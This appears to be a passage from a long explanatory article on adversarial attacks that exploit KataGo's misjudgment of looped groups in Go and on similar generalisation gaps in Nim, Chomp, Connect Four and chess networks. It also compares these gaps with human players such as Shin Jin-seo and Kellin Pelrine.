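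| Network after nine rounds, separate attacker | 28,296 | 1,401 | 5% | 1,237 |
| Transformer | 563 | 2,632 | 467% | 409 |

The first adversary's training compute is given here as 10 per cent of KataGo's. Wang and colleagues gave 14 per cent because they used a minimum figure for KataGo's compute, which is lower than the later estimate used here.

An attacker could win about half of the games by repeating the victim's entire training, so an attack is informative only if it wins more often than that with much less computation. The attack on the May 2024 network clearly meets both conditions. Starting from an old adversary, it took 293 days of computation, 0.7 per cent of the victim's total.

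Training the transformer's adversary, by contrast, took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer, and the new training alone took 73 per cent as much. The result is good evidence that transformers can share the weakness, but it doesn't show that an adversary could exploit it with little compute in a transformer trained as thoroughly as KataGo.

Most of KataGo's training went into ordinary strength, so the nine rounds give a better idea than the victim's total of how much computation it takes to defend the network. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the network to resist them. Subtracting the original adversary's computation from the ninth adversary's total leaves about 5,100 days for the attacks, which implies fewer than 300 for the defences.

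Defending against a known attack therefore takes little training. Finding the next attack takes more work, and an attacker needs only one that works. Tseng's team thinks attackers currently have the advantage. But because each defence takes so little training, the team also thinks that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

### Why the examples did not teach the rule

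A human player who has learned to count liberties doesn't need separate lessons for oblong loops and loops with small groups inside. In the researchers' examples of loop attacks, the defender could save the loop by first capturing the group inside it, which has few liberties and no good way to escape. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur would defend correctly almost every time, and that the differences between adversaries matter little to a person.

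They use this to define a strict standard called human robustness. Suppose an observer who knows everything about the game chooses moments for an ordinarily skilled person, who does not know how the game will continue, to take over from the program. If that person would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result, the program is not human-robust. All three repaired programs fail this standard because an amateur could take over at the critical moment and save the loop.

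In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained that loop fights are difficult for the network because there are so many kinds. The loop may be large or small, solid or loosely connected, with no eye, a small eye or a large one. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and the loop may also be racing against stones outside. Each group can have a different number of liberties, some of which may depend on a ko or need preparatory moves. Ten such features with only two possibilities each would give 1,024 combinations.

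Ordinary capturing races are as varied as those involving loops, and some are hard even for professionals. Self-play produces ordinary races all the time, so the network gets enough practice to judge many of them well. Wu argues that too little of this knowledge carries over to loops, which are rare in self-play. An adversary needs to find only one kind of loop that the network misjudges. It then has little reason to look for others, so defending against that adversary leaves the network's other misjudgments uncorrected.

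Too few examples cannot be the whole problem. In the nine-round experiment, games against an adversary made up 18 per cent of the training, more than 200 times the share of loop positions Wu started with. But within each round, all those games were against one adversary that repeated much the same plan. Wu's positions were more varied, but only a tiny fraction of KataGo's games started from them. No experiment has combined a large share of loop fights with a wide variety of them.

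Varied training data may still not be enough if the network can correct its errors on familiar shapes without changing how it judges groups in general. If it does count some liberties twice around a loop, it could learn exceptions for the loops in its training data without fixing the count. Its training error would fall, but it would still misjudge new kinds of loops. This would fit the results, but nobody has examined the retrained networks closely enough to tell.

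When Wu added positions from the newer adversary to the training in February 2024, that adversary's win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had after December 2022. This is a modest sign that the earlier training carried over, perhaps because the network could use what it had learned about loops. But the newer attack was also narrower and may simply have been easier to block.

### Repairs that remain untested

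One idea is to train a program against many different opponents. Tseng and colleagues mention policy-space response oracles, a method that keeps a growing population of players. It calculates how often to use each player, trains a new one to beat that mixture, and adds it to the population. A specialist in capturing loops could stay in the population even if it lost to every player that defended loops properly.

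They also mention DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego that is trained to approach an equilibrium instead of to beat its latest opponent. Stratego has an even larger game tree than Go, so size alone need not rule out the approach. But either method would still have to discover loop attacks during training, because a population of players that all evaluate loops as safe has the same blind spot as one player facing its copy.

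Training could include a wider variety of attacks if each took less computation to produce. In latent adversarial training, the attacker alters the numbers inside the network instead of searching for a board position that produces them, and the network learns to give good answers anyway. This avoids playing thousands of games to set up each trap, but the altered numbers may not correspond to any possible board position.

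*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another possible approach, MADRID. It searches for a varied collection of situations in which a program fails, and it does not need to train an adversary. The work presents it as faster and more general than the attack on KataGo, but this comparison of methods is not evidence that MADRID would find new kinds of loops in Go.

A program could also keep learning while opponents try to exploit it. All the adversaries here trained against fixed victims, so each had time to perfect one attack. If the victim learned from each loss, the attack might stop working before the adversary had mastered it. This would help most on a server that keeps its network private. Because anyone can train against a frozen copy of KataGo at home, the updated program would first face the attack in a real game, after the adversary had perfected it.

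### KataGo's networks in 2026

A stronger KataGo network with a larger, 28-block design also appeared in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because they would have had to adapt their software.

KataGo has since begun using transformer networks. According to its training site, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official version to support them. The developers describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier ones. They added the first transformers to the main training run in late August, and a transformer is now the run's strongest network with a reliable rating. In mid-September they thought training problems were still holding the transformers back.

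Apparently no one has published a test of the loop attack, old or retrained, against these networks. The site's update log, which runs to 15 September 2026, contains no reference to loops or any new defence against them. The networks' high ratings don't show whether they can resist the attack, because the ratings come only from games between KataGo networks.

The earlier transformer experiment gives reason to doubt that the new design alone has solved the problem. But KataGo's transformers have had far better training than that small network, and the results of Ju and colleagues suggest that direct links across the board can help. Training an existing adversary against one of the 2026 networks would test this. Consistent wins by the adversary would show that the weakness remains. One failed attack would not be enough to call KataGo repaired, because the adversary might only have become stuck,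 as some did during the nine rounds.

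## Similar gaps in Nim, chess and other games

Nearly all the failures described so far come from Go programs, so the cause could be particular to Go, such as the large board. If the cause is how these programs learn, similar failures should occur in other games. Solved games are the clearest tests, because researchers can check every move against perfect play instead of relying on an expert or a stronger program.

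### The winning rule in Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position. Go and chess are not impartial, because each player has their own stones or pieces.

Charles Bouton published the complete winning rule for Nim in 1901. To apply it, a player writes the size of each heap in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every column even. The table shows the calculation for heaps of 3, 4 and 5. Its last row, the nim-sum, has a 1 in each column with an odd number of ones.

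| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the twos column is odd, and only the heap of 3 has a one there. Changing that one to a zero turns 3 into 1, so the only winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 3. The opponent now faces 1, 4 and 5, with every column even. Any move changes at least one digit of just one heap, which makes some column odd. The first player can then make every column even again. An empty board also has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

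The parity problem is to decide whether a row of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Computing each column of the nim-sum requires solving this problem. A person who knows the rule can apply it to any number of heaps, but parity is often hard for neural networks to learn.

### Champions and experts

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The smallest game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the larger ones add heaps of 11 and then 13. The program learned from self-play, with 50 to 100 visits per move. The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the work, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026).

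Zhou and Riis distinguish between a champion and an expert. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position. An expert also finds a correct move in every other position that can legally arise.

They illustrate the difference with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by removing the heap of two, because only single counters then remain and neither player has a real choice. A champion needs to know only that move. An expert must also know how to play if some of the single counters have gone but the heap of two remains: take both counters from that heap if the number of single counters is even, and one if it is odd. By this strict definition, the 2022 KataGo network was not even a champion, because Wang and colleagues' adversary beat it from an empty board.

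The Nim program learned some openings well. At the start of the five-heap game, it gave the winning move a probability of 97.9 per cent. But it failed on a board with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The two heaps of 5 cancel and the heaps of 1 and 3 have a nim-sum of 2, so the only winning move is to reduce the 9 to 2, but the program's policy gave a probability of 97.4 per cent to reducing it to 1.

Search did not correct this mistake. After more than four million visits, the winning move had received about nine (0.00021 per cent). The value output for the position after that move was probably wrong too, since a favourable evaluation would have attracted more visits. Only 2,880 positions can arise from this board, so a program could have solved it with far less computation by checking them all.

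The network's accuracy fell as the number of heaps grew. With five heaps, its policy chose winning moves far more often than a random player would, but with seven it was hardly better than random. At the start of the seven-heap game, it gave nearly equal probabilities to all moves. After four million visits, two of the three winning moves had received 1.15 and 0.65 per cent of the visits.

With five heaps, the value output's reported accuracy in classifying positions as won or lost was about 90 per cent, but a network that rated every position as won would also score 90 per cent, because only 384 of the game's 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move. The policy results are therefore better evidence of what the network learned.

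### Is the network or the training at fault?

Zhou and Riis ran two controlled tests on the five-heap board. In the first, they replaced the network with two lookup tables, one for the policy and one for the value of each position, and kept the rest of the training the same. The tables reached about 80 per cent accuracy, and the policy table was about twice as accurate as the policy network. The training procedure had therefore produced enough information to learn better moves than the network did. However, a table cannot apply what it learns in one position to another, so this method works only when the program can visit most positions during training.

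The second test kept the network but gave each player their own heaps. A player who could not move lost. The best strategy in this version is to take one counter at a time and save the rest for later turns, so players don't need to calculate parity. The network learned this strategy within ten rounds of training.

Zhou and Riis conclude that the network's difficulty with parity is the main obstacle. The second test is weaker evidence for this than the first, because its modified game is easier in other ways too. The same simple move is right in every position, and the first player starts with 15 counters against 10, so it can waste a few and still win.

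The researchers used small networks and don't rule out that an AlphaZero-style program could master Nim. Their networks processed the heaps in sequence, so the output depended on the order of the heaps, which doesn't matter in Nim. A design that ignored the order might have learned more from the same games.

### Showing the network the previous position

Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, tried to make the problem easier by also showing the network the position before the opponent's last move. The current heaps alone determine the best move in Nim, but the earlier position can make the calculation much shorter.

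Suppose a player has just left heaps of 1, 4 and 5, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 2. The new nim-sum depends only on the heap that changed. In binary, 5 is 101 and 2 is 010, so all three digits changed and each column now has an odd number of 1s. To restore a nim-sum of zero, the player must flip all three digits of one heap and make it smaller. Only the 4 works, because 100 becomes 011, or 3. The network can find this move by comparing the changed heap's old and new sizes, however many other heaps are on the board.

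Riis tested this on boards with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, using a million examples labelled with the correct reply. The network given both positions learned to restore the nim-sum to zero, while the one given only the current position had low accuracy. According to *NIM*, Queen Mary University of London's interactive page about the work, the second network stayed near chance.

Riis also proved that a restricted kind of network, given a single position as input, cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size. These networks have a fixed number of layers, and a small, fixed number of inputs is always enough to activate any of their units. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers can compute anything these networks can. Complexity theorists showed in the 1980s that such circuits cannot compute parity for inputs of every length unless their size grows extremely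 fast. Ordinary neural networks can fall outside this class, so the proof doesn't explain why Zhou and Riis's program failed.

The method with two positions also requires the earlier position to have a nim-sum of zero. It lets a player keep a winning position but does not help them find the winning move on an unfamiliar board. All of Riis's experiments used labelled examples, so it is unknown whether a program would learn the same method from self-play.

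### Connect Four and Chomp

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, July 2026) compared AlphaZero with perfect play in two other games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a vertical grid of seven columns and six rows and try to get four in a line. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

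Chomp has a simple winning strategy on a square board. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length. After that, the first player answers each move in the row with the same move in the column, and vice versa. In sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, AlphaZero made a winning move whenever one existed.

The first player can always win on a rectangular board. Suppose the first player removes only the bottom-right square. If this loses, the opponent has a winning reply. But that reply would also have removed the bottom-right square if played first, so the first player could have started with it and reached the same position. This proves that a winning first move exists but doesn't identify it, and researchers still know no simple formula for finding it on large boards. Kong and colleagues therefore used a program that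 solves the positions exactly.

They compared standard AlphaZero with two variants. One saw the three most recent positions and was tried only in Chomp. The other received extra supervision. They used the perfect solver to label positions with their best moves and added a training loss term that penalized disagreement with those labels. The search and the self-play procedure stayed the same.

| Game | Program | Best moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Best moves from random positions |
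|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | Standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| | Three positions | 48.3% | 0 of 60 | 6 of 34 |
| | Extra supervision | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| | Three positions | 46.3% | 0 of 60 | 10 of 35 |
| | Extra supervision | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| | Extra supervision | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

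In every rectangular Chomp game, the standard program's first move turned a winning position into a losing one. Showing it earlier positions didn't help. Kong and colleagues point out that a Chomp move can remove a whole block of squares, so comparing two boards doesn't reveal the answer as it can in Nim.

Extra supervision helped in both games, but the results on the 10×11 board show the difference between champions and experts. The supervised program made no mistakes in 60 games played from the starting position, yet chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. It had learned the positions that usually arise in play better than the others. In Connect Four, extra supervision delayed the first mistake by about four moves on average but never produced a perfect game. The Connect Four solver also rates a quick win above a slow one, so some of the program's disagreements with it may only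 have delayed a win.

Kong and colleagues suggest that self-play sometimes trains the network on misleading results. In the standard program's Connect Four games, players in theoretically lost positions won 14.4 per cent of the time because their opponents made mistakes, and training then treats those positions as won. The supervised program had more such cases in Connect Four, 17.4 per cent, so misleading results can't fully explain the difference in accuracy.

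### Chess fortresses

A fortress in chess is a defensive position that the opponent can't break down, even with many more pieces. A person can recognise one by checking whether the attacker has any way in. If there is none, the defender can keep making safe moves until the game is drawn. A game normally counts as a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so a search may have to look a hundred turns ahead to reach the result.

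The physicist Roger Penrose popularised a position of this kind. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns. Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind the pawns, and all three bishops move only on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. Taking a trapped rook with a pawn is tempting but loses, because it opens the position.

In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues tested AlphaZero on 53 chess positions, including fortresses and Penrose's puzzles. A quickly trained version with a million visits per position solved only 3.64 per cent of them. In the original Penrose position, its value output first predicted a win for White, but after the search it estimated a win for Black.

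They then let AlphaZero start self-play games from the test positions without giving it the solutions, and it solved 96.23 per cent. When they trained it on some of the positions and tested it on others from the same set, it solved 88.24 per cent. But when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another, it solved only 11.76 per cent. Changing the counter that records progress towards the fifty-move draw in the training positions raised the score on the full set to 100 per cent. This suggests that AlphaZero had struggled partly because its long fortress games rarely reached the draw, so it could not learn that a fortress holds.

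Zahavy and colleagues report that humans can solve most of these puzzles, although they did not test human players. Chess players composed many of the positions to fool computers, so the low scores don't show how often AlphaZero fails in ordinary games.

The main proposal was to train a team of ten players that share one network. Nine of them received a reward for placing their pieces differently from the others. The team solved more puzzles than a single AlphaZero program, partly because different players found different solutions. Choosing among the players by their search results gave the team a 50-point Elo advantage in games against AlphaZero.

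The researchers tried various methods for choosing opponents during training, including policy-space response oracles, which Tseng's team later suggested as a defence for Go programs. More elaborate methods gave no substantial further gain. The researchers think this may be because chess is largely transitive, so they would not necessarily expect the same result in Go.

Zhou and Riis found a different kind of blind spot in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. In one position from a game, White could force checkmate in five moves, but the program did not find it after more than a million visits. Its policy gave the correct first move a probability of 16.5 per cent, so the search should have tried it early. Traditional chess engines use alpha-beta search, which examines the possible replies systematically and skips only those that can't change the result.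 Zhou and Riis say such a search would usually find this mate almost instantly. A person would still have to calculate the sequence, so the failure mainly reflects weak search and guidance rather than a missing general rule.

### Chess networks outside their training

A more direct way to test generalisation is to remove a kind of position from the training data and then test the network on it. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to imitate the engine Stockfish. The transformer did not learn from self-play and did not search. They started with about 528 million training positions and removed all those in which one side had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on the same colour of square.

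The network made a legal move in 97.2 per cent of positions with extra pieces, but it matched Stockfish's first choice in only 30.5 per cent of them, compared with 56.3 per cent of ordinary positions. On puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, where usually only one move is good, it scored 67.7 per cent, close to its 70.5 per cent on ordinary puzzles.

It did worst on artificial boards where White had up to 15 knights and four rooks. Most of its moves were still legal, but only 2 per cent matched Stockfish's first choice. This probably exaggerates the weakness, since White's advantage is so large that many different moves should win.

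Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play two chess variants. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start but keeps the aim of the game. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network played in six-player tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish or a related engine. It came third in standard chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde.

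On the online server Lichess, it had nearly the same rating in Chess960 (1,571) as in standard chess (1,550). The researchers suggest that its opponents there, many of them human, also rely on familiar openings and play worse when the starting position changes. Its Horde rating was only 1,178, better than 8.4 per cent of players.

These results are weak evidence about superhuman programs, because the network was an average player even in standard chess. Its input also contained no description of the rules, including the change to Black's aim in Horde. It still won 76 of 250 games as Black, perhaps because capturing pieces is useful in both games.

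### A missing rule or too few examples

Nim is the strongest evidence that a network can fail because it hasn't learned a rule. Even on the five-heap board, where training can cover much of the game, the network chose moves far less accurately than a table. Zhou and Riis point out that seeing only part of the board tells a learner almost nothing about parity. If every heap contains one counter and some heaps are hidden, the visible heaps don't show whether the total is odd or even. A network that takes nearly all the heaps into account may therefore do no better than chance.

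If Wu's double-counting theory is right, a nearly correct rule is enough in Go except around large loops. The failures in Nim and Go may therefore both involve a general rule that the networks haven't learned, though the rule is hard to learn for different reasons in each game.

The network's weakness in Horde comes mainly from missing experience, since it had not been trained on such games and had no information about the changed aim. Rectangular Chomp doesn't fit either explanation well. A solver can identify the program's mistakes, but a human beginner has no simple rule for correcting them, so they are not generalisation gaps in the sense used for Go.

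Fortresses have features of both. AlphaZero solved most of them once it had practised on similar positions, so a shortage of examples clearly mattered. But practising on one Penrose position hardly helped it with the other, although a person can apply the same argument to both, about whether the attacker has a way in. KataGo's training on loops had a similar limit, since adversaries kept finding new kinds that it misjudged. Training AlphaZero on several families of fortresses and testing it on another would help show whether it needs more variety or cannot easily learn the general argument from examples.

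## Why human and machine gaps differ

A person who sees why one chess fortress holds can usually apply the argument to another, but AlphaZero hardly managed to do this. People still lose to these programs because they have different weaknesses. In July 2026, the best Go player in the world needed a head start to beat KataGo. More than three years earlier, an amateur had given KataGo a far larger head start and won.

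### Shin Jin-seo's match with two stones

Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul to mark ten years since Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo. He took Black with two handicap stones, an advantage of about 18 points according to Son, who reported on the opening game. Shin chose the handicap himself because, he said, "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He thought a third stone would have made him the favourite.

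The conditions helped Shin in other ways. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in *go lives* that KataGo also played without its mode for handicap games. In that mode, the program plays as if its opponent searches less than it does, so it takes more risks to catch up.

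Shin lost the opening game on 17 July. KataGo began with an unfamiliar approach to one of his corners. Shin judged it to be about a one-point mistake, but said it made a month of preparation useless, and he never got to play the game he wanted. At move 103, he tried to split White's stones in the centre from those at the bottom, and the estimate turned in KataGo's favour for the first time. He resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind.

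Two days later he won by 4.5 points. Shin played more than 50 moves of the Flying Dagger, a long opening that had once troubled Go programs, without error, and this settled a quarter of the board. He had planned to avoid fights, but at move 102 he cut a large white group in two and came out ahead. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes him as saying that he would not have made the cut if he had been short of time. On 21 July, he won the deciding game by 11.5 points. According to The Korea Times, his estimated winning chances never fell below 95 per cent.

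Morse told Lantz that KataGo's known weakness with loops played no part in these wins. He thought Shin could have tried to exploit it, but that doing so would have been "lame". The Flying Dagger opening was the closest the match came to a known trouble spot, but KataGo's developers had trained it specially on that opening, and the match reports describe no mistake by the program there. Shin had memorised the sequence, which helped him by leaving less of the board on which to lose his lead. Morse suggests that KataGo played into the opening because it looked too hard for a human. This is doubtful, because outside its handicap mode the program predicts its opponent's moves with its own network and has no separate model of people.

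After the match, Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. He had never beaten a program of similar strength at that handicap in practice games, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Morse estimates that the Chinese program FineArt wins about 90 per cent of its casual two-stone games against professionals, who have a minute per move. If Shin's chance in each game had been only 10 per cent, he would have won at least two of three about 3 per cent of the time, compared with about 22 per cent if his chance had been 30 per cent. The result suggests that a well-prepared Shin with plenty of time does better than 10 per cent, but three games are too few to show that he is the favourite.

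### Kellin Pelrine gives nine stones

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, is much weaker than Shin. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at amateur 6 dan when he was active, roughly the level of an international master in chess. He studied the adversary's games against KataGo, then copied its attack on looped groups without computer help during play.

Pelrine's main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo program run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot then available on the KGS server. He played it under the server's normal conditions for people and won 14 of 15 games, or 93 per cent. With so few games, the true rate could be from about 68 to nearly 100 per cent. FAR AI reports that in the game he lost, he captured the loop as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

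| | Shin Jin-seo | Kellin Pelrine |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | by early 2023 |
| Opponent | KataGo, 20 seconds per move | JBXKata005, a customised KataGo |
| Handicap | received two stones | none |
| Result | won 2 of 3 | won 14 of 15 |
| Method | ordinary play with a prepared opening | attack on looped groups |

Pelrine then gave the same bot handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and Wang and colleagues report that he won each time. Morse values a full extra move at about 14 points, so nine stones are worth well over 100. The nine stones also made the attack harder to start, because they surrounded the area where Pelrine wanted to build his inside group. By move 141 he had closed a ring around the loop, but the ring was full of defects. The bot could easily have made a living group inside the ring or captured important stones, but it did neither and resigned at move 227.

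Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. KataGo played with a network that Wu had trained for a tournament, which was at least as strong as the 2022 network in the main experiments. Against KataGo, Pelrine had his inside group ready by move 36. By move 95, he had arranged the surrounding stones so that KataGo's best local move was to fill the gap in its own loop.

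As Morse says, the original attack no longer works because the developers have trained KataGo on the positions it misjudged. But *Positional adversarial training* describes newer attacks that beat the network of December 2023, and Pelrine reproduced those by hand in 2024. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all of them. There is no public record of anyone trying a newer attack on the version that Shin played.

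### A beginner completes the circle

The adversary Pelrine learned the attack from is a very weak Go player, ranked around 17 kyu on KGS. Kyu ranks count down from about 30 for a complete beginner to 1, and the dan ranks start above that, so the adversary was more than 20 ranks below Pelrine. It lost both its games against Tony Wang, a novice and one of the lead authors, yet it beats KataGo, which at the same settings would beat any professional who did not know the attack.

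FAR AI predicts that the adversary would have lost to the novice even if its search had not modeled him as playing like KataGo, but no one has tested this.

Pelrine doesn't belong in this circle because he would also beat the novice. He combined ordinary skill at Go with one new idea, which worked even on programs he had not studied. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The adversary, without further training, had won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits.

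The two results are good evidence that Pelrine had learned a general plan, while much of what the adversary had learned depended on one opponent's replies. They are not directly comparable, though, because Leela Zero searched less against Pelrine than against the adversary, the adversary's search kept predicting KataGo's moves even when it played Leela Zero, and Pelrine is far better than the adversary at the rest of the game.

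### Rules that people can explain

In the Go Magic interview, Wu describes a rule of thumb that players use to recognise false eyes. An eye away from the edge is usually false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonally next to it. A looped group can break this rule. For example, a shape called the two-headed dragon lives with two eyes that look false.

People also get this wrong at first, and some ask why the group isn't dead. But they usually understand the shape quickly once someone explains it. The rule of thumb is a substitute for checking whether the opponent can cut the stones apart, which a person can do directly. Someone who knows this can trace the connection around a loop of any size. Wu says that networks instead seem to need enough examples of each variation to become mostly correct.

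The experiments support part of this account. Networks trained on thousands of loop fights still misjudged new kinds of loops, while Pelrine learned a plan from game records and applied it to several programs. But the experiments don't show how the networks or Pelrine represent the problem. Wu's idea that the networks double count liberties is still a conjecture. No controlled study has measured how many examples an amateur needs to judge loops correctly. The claim that people would nearly always defend loops properly rests on expert opinion, though the positions do look simple.

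*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* treats the mistake as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. The post's writer had been certain that strong programs understood liberties and living groups, and was surprised by the mistake.

Wu replied that the faulty count in his theory is also a simple concept, and easier to compute than the correct one. This would explain how a program could become very strong without learning what a beginner means by a liberty. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if a slightly wrong version of a concept is as easy to learn as the right one, there is no reason to consider the right one especially natural.

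People don't play mainly by explicit rules either. Wu describes his own play as mostly snap recognition of shapes, with some reading and a lot of fuzzy judgement. But a person can stop when a shape looks odd, count the liberties and overrule the first impression. This checking takes time and concentration, which run short over a five-hour game, and people make mistakes when they do it. A program applies its network in the same way to every position in a search, however long the search is.

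### Many small errors and a few huge ones

Morse thinks Shin read ahead better than KataGo in all three games, but KataGo was much better at judging the positions at the end of each line. A player may read out two completely different continuations, one leaving him nine points ahead and the other seven, and be unable to tell which is better. Morse's view differs from that of most people, who assume that programs beat them by calculating further.

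Morse's experience gives some reason to doubt that people read as well as KataGo. He once studied a game KataGo had played against itself and thought it had missed a clever move that came about 50 moves later. The program's records showed that it had found the move. Morse says it played into that line anyway because this looked like the most complicated way to try to avoid a one-point loss. KataGo's short thinking time in Seoul may have narrowed this gap.

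The deciding game in Seoul shows how small human errors can be. Shin started with a lead of about 18.5 points and won by 11.5, so he lost 7 points over 111 moves, an average of 0.06 points per move. He gave up some of those points deliberately to simplify the position. Morse says programs normally beat people in a slow grind, in which five errors of a fifth of a point add up to one visible mistake. A person reviewing such a game can't point to the move that lost it.

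Shin would have lost the game if he had given up the same 7 points from an even position. If he had played Black without komi, the game would have been roughly level. Morse points this out but doesn't believe that Shin is really so close, and the other two games also suggest that he isn't. Shin lost 14 points from his starting lead in the second game and about 47 in the first.

KataGo's errors are distributed differently from a human's. In ordinary play it loses fewer points through mistakes than any human, but when it misjudges a loop of stones it can lose by 50 or 100 points. A rating based on ordinary games mainly reflects the small errors, because the huge ones that an adversary looks for almost never come up.

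People can also play badly in unfamiliar positions. In the opening game, a move that Shin thought was slightly bad upset his plan, and he then lost his whole advantage. But two days later he played a different opening. KataGo's network does not change between games, so a player who finds a winning plan can use it again until the developers train a new network.

The comparison is limited because no one can make a fixed copy of a professional and play millions of games against it. In the discussion under the 2023 post, one commenter imagined searching a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen for weaknesses this way. The post's author expected the search to find flaws, but only ones that another top grandmaster could exploit. This seems plausible, since a weak player has apparently never found a repeatable way to beat a champion, but it hasn't been tested.

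### What programs showed people

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its match with Lee Sedol shocked the people watching. It was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, placed diagonally against an enemy stone and further from the edge than players considered normal. Later programs have also changed how professionals think about openings. Players used to treat many corner sequences as fixed. Morse says they learned from programs to stop almost any sequence partway through and play elsewhere if the rest of the board made that better.

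KataGo has even found new moves on very small boards. People had tried to work out best play on the 7×7 board since at least the 1990s. Wu had KataGo analyse the board for months, and it confirmed many of their lines but also found a surprising move, several moves into one variation, that seems to gain Black a point under Japanese rules. The analysis is strong but not a proof, because no computer can yet check every line on a board that size.

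In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can learn such ideas. They searched AlphaZero's chess network for patterns of activity that corresponded to concepts, and kept only those that they could teach to another network and that human games did not seem to contain. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions illustrating the concepts and studied AlphaZero's moves. All four did better on new positions of the same kinds. The study had only four participants and no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

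In a much larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a program to rate 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. Move quality rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves became better.

A program graded the moves in the study. In most positions it is far stronger than the players, so a move that matches its choice is usually good. But professionals now study with similar programs, and copying the openings these programs choose raises their score even if it wins them no more games. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from understanding and how much from memory.

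The Seoul match suggests that players have learned something useful from programs. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on it, told The Korea Times that without ten years of training with programs, even three stones would have been difficult. This is only his opinion, but Shin's opening in the second game is an example of such learning. But Morse says top players now apply few of these lessons in games against one another.

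A program doesn't explain its moves, so players have to work out the reasons themselves. Morse guesses that a move will gain half a point, checks KataGo's estimate, finds that the move loses three, and revises his theory. He thinks weaker players often skip this step and treat the program as an answer sheet. Strong players sometimes disagree with the program. In commentaries on his world championship games, Shin has pointed out KataGo recommendations that he believed were wrong.

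### The word "superhuman"

In the title of their paper, Wang and colleagues called the Go programs they had beaten superhuman. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* used the same results to argue that a program that strong amateurs can beat should not be called superhuman.

One commenter objected that a computer had found the attack, using a substantial fraction of the computation that went into KataGo, and that people had merely carried it out. The author replied that chess players regularly prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. Nobody can memorise a winning reply to every move, so the computer has to provide an idea that a person can apply to new positions. This fairly describes what Pelrine did, since he had no help during his games and faced positions that were not in the records.

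The objection is partly valid for the years before the discovery. KataGo appeared in 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it constantly. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness before the adversary did. Until then, no human player could beat KataGo in practice.

Shin's match supports calling KataGo superhuman in ordinary play, because the strongest human player needed two stones, favourable time limits and a prepared opening to win two games out of three. But a prepared amateur beat the KataGo networks of 2022 and 2023 at settings that would normally be superhuman, and newly trained adversaries could still beat the network of May 2024. "Superhuman" is accurate for KataGo's results against people who play normally, but misleading if it suggests that the program judges every position better than they do.

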